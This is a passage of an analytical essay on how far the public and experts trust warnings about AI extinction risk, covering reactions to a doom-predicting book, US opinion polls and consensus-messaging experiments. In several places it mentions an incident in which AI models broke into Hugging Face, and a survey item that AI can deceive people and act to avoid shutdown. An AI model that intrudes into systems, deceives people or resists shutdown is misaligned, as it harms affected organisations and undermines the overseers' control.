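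That reply is logically correct but doesn't justify near-certainty. If nothing observed so far can distinguish the two views, the evidence can't have made one of them overwhelmingly likely. Each side can also interpret new events to fit its own view. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an admirer of the book could say the book had led us to expect it, while Barnett and his colleagues could call it a fault for developers to find and fix. The incident would be much better evidence if both sides had said beforehand how likely they thought it was.

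Some of the book's critics were allies. *The title is reasonable* (2025), a LessWrong essay by the user Raemon, lists their objections. Some thought the authors had exaggerated, and some disliked the most extreme views getting the most attention. Others thought the authors were wildly overconfident and that this would "cost them/us credibility". Garfinkel had raised the same worry three years earlier. He thought that people who state extreme probabilities without a strong justification are easier to dismiss and can make everyone around them look "cultish".

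Raemon replied that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe their title, having said the same thing for years, and that authors should state what they believe. The claim is also narrower than the title sounds, because it covers only a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding, and the book doesn't confidently predict when one will arrive. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to a friend holding poison, even though a doctor might just save him.

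This refutes the charge of dishonesty. It does less for credibility, because sincere people can still be overconfident, and most people who see the cover will never read the supplement. But it would be worse if authors who were nearly certain of disaster published 20% to sound reasonable, because nobody could learn anything from their estimates. Garfinkel also thought that people should never misstate how worried they are.

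Allies who think the book is overconfident can publish their own estimates. Raemon wanted somebody to argue publicly that everyone would probably die but that it was hard to know. One critic, whose probabilities came to a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI, rejected the authors' near-certainty but agreed that the situation was very dire. Whether the title cost the field credibility depends on how audiences reacted, and one small source of evidence is a survey at a Harvard event about the book.

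### Endorsement without the reasons

Raemon was encouraged by how many people in national security had agreed to endorse the book. Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who had been on the edge of the community for years, thinks this sort of success can backfire. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century, rather than stop it.

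His examples come from the community's history. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, as Coefficient Giving was then called, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Elon Musk's part in founding OpenAI fits the same pattern. Each of them took the power of AI seriously and responded by funding its development. Supporters who accept on trust that AI matters enormously, without understanding why it might be uncontrollable, have little to stop them from drawing the opposite conclusion to the one campaigners wanted.

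LessWrong readers disputed much of the essay. Landau-Taylor had treated delay as a way of waiting for better governments, but readers objected that most people who want delay want time for technical research, and that many policy groups don't aim to slow AI but work on transparency or funding for safety research. He also saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. One reader answered that it makes sense to build defences against asteroids without knowing when one will come. Another said that people in the field had mostly avoided governments until a few years earlier precisely because they feared a military programme.

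These replies correct his picture of what the field wants, but they don't show that officials will want the same thing once they believe AI is powerful. However, governments don't need to hear warnings about extinction to race. Trump dismissed those warnings and still wanted to stay ahead of China.

### Signs of independence

The ten people in the invented example could have avoided misleading anyone by publishing two numbers, the 5% from their own reasoning and the 50% they were prepared to act on. Publishing their reasons would help even more, because readers could see whether people reached the same conclusion in different ways. Geoffrey Hinton's worry that digital minds can instantly share what they learn differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from evolution, so his agreement adds some support for their conclusion. In June 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published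 a list of the points on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Someone who rejects several steps of an argument has evidently examined it, so his acceptance of the other steps is stronger evidence for them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials publicly by default, so that people outside the community can challenge their claims.

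Groups could also ask members for estimates before and after discussion. If the first estimates vary widely and the second cluster around the most admired person's figure, an outsider should give more weight to the first, unless members can say which argument changed their minds. A blunter test is to ask each member how much their estimate would change if Yudkowsky announced that he had been wrong.

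Agreement also means more in a group whose members can safely disagree. Garfinkel published his criticism on the effective altruism movement's own forum. One commenter was surprised that the rules allowed it, and others replied that a ban would do far more harm than the essay. But people discouraged Luke Kemp and a co-author from publishing a paper that criticised the methods of existential risk research, and the two worried about losing funding. When they said so in public, a prominent member of the movement apologised for what they had gone through and offered to pay for more criticism like theirs.

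## Whom the public trusts about AI

Most people hear about AI risk from the news, often from a company chief or a famous scientist, and will never read the forums where AI safety researchers argue about whom to believe. Opinion polls can help show whether the public is worried, whether it trusts the people who warn it, and whether it thinks those people are sincere. These are separate questions, because someone can believe that a chief executive fears his own product, and be frightened by what he says, without trusting him to do anything about it.

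### How worried people are

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026, when the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei published his essay. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which the agency rounds to about two-thirds.

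These answers are easy to over-interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned, because so much would be lost, and the words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree. Politico's question is closer to a question about probability, though people may differ on what counts as "moderate" or "significant". The 17% are harder to interpret. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher gave extinction or something similar a probability of 5% or 10%, and it seems unlikely that one adult in six has worked out a far higher figure. Some of them probably chose the strongest answer to show how alarmed they were.

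Concern about human survival also differs from concern about machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a poll published on 18 September and reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also wanted development slowed but not stopped.

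*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adates from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted the government to protect workers. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

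A respondent could give any of these answers without having thought about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. A pollster who recorded only that he was worried would not know whether he had his job or *The Terminator* in mind.

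Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. The figures are so close partly because the polls offered different answer options. In Pew's survey, 16% of respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure would be 75%. The two polls can't show whether opinion changed between February and September, but they show that the company leaders were addressing a public that was already uneasy.

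### Changes since 2023

YouGov has tracked opinion over time by repeatedly asking people, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people at the time. The share was 43% of 1,989 adults that November, according to YouGov, and 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs.

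Concern fell by ten points in about 20 months, a period that included the extinction statement, which hundreds of experts signed. The statement may have kept concern from falling further, but it did not cause a lasting rise. Concern began to grow again between March and June 2025.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

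Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a similar dip and recovery in the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports 40% for 2023, 31% for 2025 and 39% for 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly moved in the opposite direction. It rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

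Warnings of extinction from AI became common in the spring of 2023, and over the next two years people grew slightly more trusting of businesses that use AI. These trends don't fit the idea that the warnings steadily eroded the public's trust. However, Gallup asked about businesses in general, not about the people who give the warnings, and their reputation could have changed differently.

The warnings of September 2026 do not seem to have changed public opinion much either. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Some of that rise could be chance.

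### Company leaders and independent scientists

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 21% trusted them somewhat, and 3% trusted them a lot.

Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in late May whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) concludes that people trust scientists but not CEOs. It reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", while 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34% trusted them "not at all".

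Morning Consult's figures for scientists and chief executives aren't directly comparable. The figure for scientists combines two answers, while the 13% for chief executives counts only the stronger one, "a lot". Another 53% of respondents gave an answer between "a lot" and "not at all" or had no opinion, so the share who trusted chief executives at least somewhat could be anywhere from 13% to 66%. The public probably does trust scientists more, since Quinnipiac found so little trust in company leaders, but Morning Consult's published figures don't prove it.

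The network that commissioned the survey presented it at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The network therefore had some reason to prefer results that flattered the industry, which makes the poor showing of chief executives a little more believable. When asked whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, 34% of all adults chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% were not sure. The network also highlighted the heaviest users of AI, who preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%.

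| Who | Trusted to do what | Trust "a lot" or "some" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientists | Make decisions about AI | 54% | Washington AI Network, May 2026 |
| The general public | Make decisions about AI | 47% | Same survey |
| State governments | Make decisions about AI | 41% | Same survey |
| Congress | Make decisions about AI | 36% | Same survey |
| Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% | Gallup, 2026 |
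| Leaders of AI companies | Nothing specified | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, asked more directly about safety. According to the polling firm Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the most trusted sources of guidance were AI researchers at universities and international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits, and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

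The institute, which published its call to prohibit superintelligence that same October, had an interest in finding that people trust non-profit researchers and want strict rules. Respondents also read in the questionnaire that "many AI researchers believe" AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. That is an argument from authority, and it may have influenced later answers. The ranking of sources seems fairly reliable, though, because university researchers came ahead of non-profits like the institute, and Morning Consult's respondents also put independent scientists first.

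Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on safety, well above the average. People who knew most about AI's abilities were also slightly more likely than average to trust nobody, at 26%, while those who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as academics. But the knowledge test favored one side of the debate. For instance, it counted "yes" as the correct answer when it asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had followed the safety field's work would have scored better.

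Trusting a group such as "university researchers" is of little help when its members disagree. Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li, both professors, took opposite sides on California's SB 1047.

### Whether the leaders mean it

Politico's pollsters asked adults what they made of AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believed it. Only 26% agreed with a charge common in commentary about AI, that the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

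If about half of adults think the leaders are sincere and only 24% trust them, at least a quarter must think them sincere without trusting them. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls taken about two weeks apart with differently worded questions. These people may take the leaders' warnings seriously and conclude that a man who keeps building a product he believes could kill everyone shouldn't be in charge of it.

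People can also worry about AI without believing its leaders are honest. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and about half thought the warnings were sincere, so at least one respondent in eight saw the risk without saying the warnings were sincere.

In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% trusted people like Amodei and Altman, but 77% wanted at least as much caution as the two had just called for. This 77% comprised 30% who wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety and 47% who wanted them to slow down. Even if it slowed development, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Distrust of the leaders appears to have made respondents want someone else to check the safety of AI.

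### Why AI scientists get poor ratings

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. They used data from 2023 to 2025 from a national probability panel, whose members are a random sample of the population rather than volunteers. The comparison covered five factors:

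- credibility;
- prudence, or taking care to avoid harm;
- unbiasedness;
- self-correction, or willingness to put mistakes right;
- benefit to the public.

AI scientists received the most negative ratings of the three groups when the factors were combined. The difference came mainly from one part of the prudence factor, the perception that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

A single factor can have this effect. Suppose people give climate scientists 6 out of 10 on all five factors, and give AI scientists 6 on four of them but 3 on prudence. The averages are 6 and 5.4, so AI scientists rate lower overall even though people consider them just as credible and unbiased. The real scores may be less neat, but the study's main finding is about prudence more than competence or honesty. Campaigners would be misusing it if they quoted it as proof that the public thinks AI scientists are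 dishonest.

This factor would count against AI scientists more than climate scientists, who study damage that other people's emissions cause. AI scientists make the technology that people are worried about, so the public can reasonably hold them responsible when it does something unexpected.

This also limits what we can learn from the study about the AI safety field. Most people who hear "AI scientists" probably think of those who build AI rather than those who warn about it. Geoffrey Hinton would surely agree that AI science is having unintended consequences, and anyone he persuades should agree too. A successful campaign about AI risk would therefore lower the ratings of AI scientists on this item, but so would an unrelated loss of faith in them, and we can't tell from the rating alone which has happened.

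Walter and his colleagues considered whether people were wary simply because AI was new. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that views of AI scientists did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, although AI became more familiar in everyday life. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because one year is short and AI kept changing.

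*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey, found the same unease. Of the 2,519 adults questioned online in October 2025, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. But 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes, so at least a fifth expected both.

### Science, party and deference

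Political ideology and media habits predicted people's views of climate science, and of science in general, much better than their views of AI. Walter concluded in 2025 that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

Eom and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their survey, in which 47% of Republicans, 49% of Democrats and 50% of independents put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society. The parties differed, however, in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If people's fear of AI had depended mainly on their trust in scientists, the parties should have differed in fear too.

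The Wisconsin team also sorted respondents by what it calls the "cultural authority of science", which combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society.

| Cultural authority of science | See high risk to society from AI | See high benefit to society from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% |
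| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% |

People who were most inclined to defer to scientists were twice as likely as the least inclined to expect large benefits from AI. Part of this link arises because the measure of deference includes confidence in the benefits of science. Fear of AI was slightly more common among the least deferential (top row) than the most deferential (bottom row), the opposite of what we would expect if the public had learned to fear AI mainly by deferring to worried scientists. One possible reason is that scientists disagree about AI, so a person who defers to them may end up either alarmed or reassured.

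A party gap had appeared by September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap had been much smaller around the start of June, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans agreed on a similar question (YouGov, 2026).

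President Trump dismissed fears of extinction that month, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. But in YouGov's longer series, conservatives were about as concerned as in 2023, while liberals had become more concerned. Many liberals may have become more worried because they did not trust this administration to control AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.

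The partisan gap is smaller on some questions. Politico found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and 60% of those who voted for Trump, saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Most of Trump's voters therefore disagreed with him about this.

### Why polls can't show what caused the distrust

A poll taken after the warnings about AI can't show whether they raised or lowered trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac would have found that 74% of adults distrusted these leaders if 60% had distrusted them before anyone warned about AI and the warnings had put off another 14%. It would have found the same if 80% had distrusted them at first and the warnings had won some people over. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much people would have trusted the leaders without the warnings.

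An earlier poll with the same question would help, but many people have come to fear for their jobs since then. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. We would expect this pattern if fear for jobs caused the distrust, though something else could have caused both.

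People also worry about AI for reasons other than extinction. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% of adults expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm employment. These concerns would have given most of them reason to distrust AI companies even if no chief executive had ever mentioned extinction.

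In the Annenberg survey, 1,241 people answered twice, first in February or March and then in June or July. Their general view of AI hardly changed, even though Anthropic had called for a slowdown just before the second round. In the full samples, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. This suggests that a data centre planned nearby can change minds faster than a company's warning, although many respondents may not have heard the warning.

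Incidents are another likely cause. By September, most people who had heard the warnings could also have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, so the polls can't separate the two effects. Earlier, a participant in a discussion published by The Argument worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

Americans also distrust many institutions that have never issued a warning about AI. About four in ten trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The 27% who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly is close to the 24% who trusted the leaders of AI companies, even though most businesses have never told the public that their products might end humanity. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but they give some reason to think that AI leaders would be unpopular even if they had never given such warnings.

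These polls are also limited evidence of the AI safety field's credibility, because the pollsters mostly asked about company leaders and "AI scientists", who are largely the people whose work the field criticises. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman may trust Yoshua Bengio more as a result, or may have stopped listening to anybody who talks about AI.

A better survey would ask the same people how much they trust named researchers and campaign groups before and after a major warning, and record who had heard it. But people who follow news about AI differ from those who don't in age, education and politics, and probably in how much they trusted experts to begin with. To rule out these differences as an explanation for any change in trust, researchers would have to choose at random who hears the warning.

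## What experiments show about endorsements and arguments

An experiment on warnings about AI needs to measure at least two effects, because the same warning can make people more afraid of a danger and less trusting of whoever warned them.

### How belief can rise while trust falls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks some danger from AI has a 10% chance of being real and a speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable speaker would have a 90% chance of warning her if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. An unreliable speaker would have a 90% chance of warning her either way, perhaps because he enjoys the attention. The speaker then warns her.

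| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance of a warning | Probability of the case and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real, speaker reliable | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Danger real, speaker unreliable | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| No danger, speaker reliable | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| No danger, speaker unreliable | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |

The last column adds up to 54%, the overall chance of hearing a warning. The danger is real in the first two rows, which account for 9 of those 54 percentage points, so her belief in it rises from 10% to about 17%. The speaker is reliable in the first and third rows, which also add up to 9 points, so her trust in him falls from 50% to about 17%.

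Her reasoning is sound, because she thought the danger was unlikely, and so the most likely explanation of what she heard was a false alarm from an unreliable speaker. If she had initially thought the danger was 90% likely, her trust would have fallen only to about 48%. The people who most doubt the danger therefore have the most reason to lose trust in someone who warns them about it, even if he is right.

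Because she now trusts him less, his next warning will persuade her less. If he warns her about a second, unrelated danger that she also thinks is 10% likely, her belief in it will rise only to about 12%, and her trust in him will fall to about 4%. A campaigner who measured only her belief in each danger would count both warnings as successes.

The result depends on what she expects unreliable people to do. If she thinks they usually offer reassurance and warn only 10% of the time, whether or not there is a danger, the same warning raises her belief in the danger to about 36% and her trust in the speaker to about 64%. A warning can therefore damage a speaker's credibility with one audience and improve it with another that was equally unconvinced of the danger.

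### What people infer when scientists agree

Researchers have studied this kind of reasoning more closely for climate change than for AI. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested what Americans infer about the climate and climate scientists from consensus messages. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,545 people and first analysed a control group of 847, who were told only the level of consensus.

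Each participant imagined five levels of agreement among climate scientists that people are changing the climate: 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%. At each level, they rated from 0 to 100 their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of scientists on each side. Skill meant the ability to discover the truth, and bias meant a tendency to express the same opinion whatever the evidence.

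Belief in human-caused climate change rose by an average of 2.4 points for every 10 points of extra consensus. The perceived skill of scientists who agreed with the consensus rose by 1.5 points, and their perceived bias rose by 1.1. Participants seem to have recognised that nearly all scientists in a field may agree because they are good at their jobs or because they would all say the same thing anyway.

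Orchinik and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that splits the effect of consensus on belief into a direct part and an indirect part, in which consensus changes people's opinion of the scientists and that opinion changes their belief. The indirect part was 45% of the total (up to about 40% in the abstract), mostly through perceived skill. In two further samples it was 40% and 9%, so its size is very uncertain. The experimenters varied the level of consensus but not people's opinion of the scientists, so the model can't prove that a better opinion caused the stronger belief.

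The researchers also tried to change participants' opinion of climate scientists directly. Some participants first read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised their rating of the scientists' skill by about 2 points and their belief in climate change by 2.4. Others read about the institutions that limit bias in the field. This worked slightly less well, with little effect on perceived bias and no clear effect on belief.

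Individual responses varied a lot around the averages. About a quarter of the control group tended to believe less in climate change as consensus rose, and 54% lowered their rating when it went from 97% to 99%. Near-total agreement may look like a conspiracy to some people. But ratings on a 100-point scale vary by chance, so even if the last two points of consensus made no difference to anybody, up to half of the participants would still have given a lower number. They were also responding to five hypothetical surveys in a row, whereas people normally hear one figure.

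### From belief to policy

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* is the best available summary of this research. It is a preregistered meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, meaning that the researchers published their plan before pooling the results. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 10,527 people. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

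| Effect of one consensus message on | Meta-analysis of 43 experiments | 27-country experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in what the scientists say | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | – | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | – | 0.02 |

People readily learn what experts think from the message, but it changes their own beliefs only a little. An effect of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen person who has seen the message has about a 65% chance of giving a higher estimate of scientists' agreement than someone who hasn't. For the effect of 0.12 on beliefs, the corresponding chance is about 53%, where 50% would mean no effect.

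Researchers disagree about whether telling people about the scientific consensus also changes the policies they support. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his co-authors argued in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* that learning about the consensus makes people more likely to believe that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and that these beliefs then increase their support for action. Većkalov and colleagues, who included van der Linden, found no such increase when they compared people who had read the consensus message with people who hadn't. An earlier meta-analysis, which also covered other kinds of messages about climate change, found none either.

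These results conflict less than they seem to. If a message strengthens belief by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief adds half a standard deviation of support, support should rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. The 27-country experiment put the effect on support between −0.03 and 0.08, a range that includes 0.05. Both sides could accept that one message makes very little difference to policy support.

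These messages may also provoke reactance, the anger and silent counterarguing of people who feel someone is trying to persuade them. Some experimenters found reactance among Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed this, but still found that conservatives considered the messages more manipulative than liberals did. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to see whether reactance did any harm. The messages moved attitudes towards the scientific view by 0.09 standard deviations overall, 0.11 among liberals and 0.06 among conservatives. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the average effect on conservatives was not negative.

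This is fairly good evidence that consensus messages don't backfire on beliefs about the climate. It is weaker evidence that the messages don't damage scientists' credibility, because Rode and colleagues measured attitudes to climate change, not to scientists. A message that made a conservative slightly more worried would count as a small success even if the person found it manipulative.

Explaining why a consensus deserves weight may help correct false beliefs on some subjects. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) taught Americans who held false beliefs why scientific agreement is valuable and how to recognise it, then showed them a news article about a consensus. For genetically engineered food, this corrected more misperceptions than the consensus alone, but it didn't seem to work for climate change.

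All this research concerns subjects on which scientists overwhelmingly agree. Campaigners cannot truthfully say that 97% of AI researchers expect a catastrophe. They have figures such as the 47% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That share is below the lowest level of agreement that Orchinik and colleagues tested. The effect of such a figure depends on what listeners expected, so someone who assumed nearly all AI researchers were worried might find it reassuring.

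A second message in the 27-country experiment is closer to a typical warning about AI because it adds a judgement about urgency. It told people that 88% of climate scientists also agreed that climate change is a crisis. Readers raised their estimates of how many scientists held this view, but they became hardly more likely to hold it themselves. The extra sentence did not increase worry or support for action.

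### Who gives the warning about AI

No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning of extinction from AI and varied only whether it came from a scientist, a chief executive, a celebrity or a departing employee. The nearest is "Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?" (Zhang, 2026, *Data for*). In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including scientists, AI companies, the government and an AI system.

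Zhang measured trust in science and trust in AI before and after the post, so the data could show whether a warning lowers trust as well as raising fear. But the study divided AI risks into "visible" and "invisible" ones and did not test a warning of extinction. Trust in one speaker may also change without changing trust in science as a whole. Each of the six sources had only about 106 participants, so a difference between two sources would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be detected reliably. That is far larger than the effect of a typical consensus message on belief.

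Other experimenters have tested the content of warnings without varying who gives them. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines strengthened belief in an AI catastrophe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. These readers' views changed substantially in one sitting, whereas people who read neutral articles reacted in much the same way whether or not the wording made AI sound human. People do respond to warnings about AI, but these experiments don't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the people quoted.

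In Severin Field's survey, AI experts rated a passage by Stuart Russell as more plausible and convincing than the other readings, which included Bill Joy's warning about technology and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Field suggests that arguments backed by an expert are better received than alarming scenarios. But here too the passages differed in content as well as author, so the experts may simply have thought Russell's argument was better.

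### Endorsements against explanations

A 2024 AI Impacts poll came closest to comparing an endorsement with explanations. AI Impacts' report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes the poll as "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, gave their P(doom) before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. One of these arguments appealed to expert opinion. Its text, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, names the groups best placed to judge the risk and includes the claim that their median members often give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction or something similar, without mentioning any of their reasons.

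Of the eleven arguments, the appeal to experts did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. The most effective arguments were about familiar human problems becoming unmanageable, such as people using AI to invent other catastrophic technologies, or events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent opponent came next.

One of AI Impacts' readers suggested that the appeal to authority may have worked, but moved people towards a number lower than their own. This explains the result better than the idea that such appeals fail. Participants began with an average P(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate if she trusts them. The same 5% might alarm someone who had never considered the possibility.

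The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts doesn't say that it assigned the arguments at random, and with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 would have read each. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. It was third worst at raising estimates, yet participants found it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut his estimate from 26% to 0%. The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points.

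Counterarguments had a larger effect than most of the arguments. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first round was tiny, but the results suggest that a warning that persuades people on its own may not persuade them once they hear a reply.

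Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in the summer of 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script gave the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the mention of the three men with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and both groups took future risks more seriously.

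A listener who thinks that company leaders would issue warnings anyway should respond this way, since an incident doesn't depend on their honesty. But these were different groups of people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The participants also had to take the account of the incident on trust. Without random assignment, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from dropping the three names.

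Persuading people that the danger is real may also matter less for policy than campaigners assume. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. They also see little strong evidence that warnings by authority figures increased public interest in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners looking for a message that gets people to act, so their results don't contradict the experiments in which warnings of extinction changed beliefs.

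### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from a moderator, Greg Kestin, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

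Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median jumped 20 points by moving up one range. The average, which gives a better idea of the change, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most participants (61%) stayed in the same range.

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
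|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

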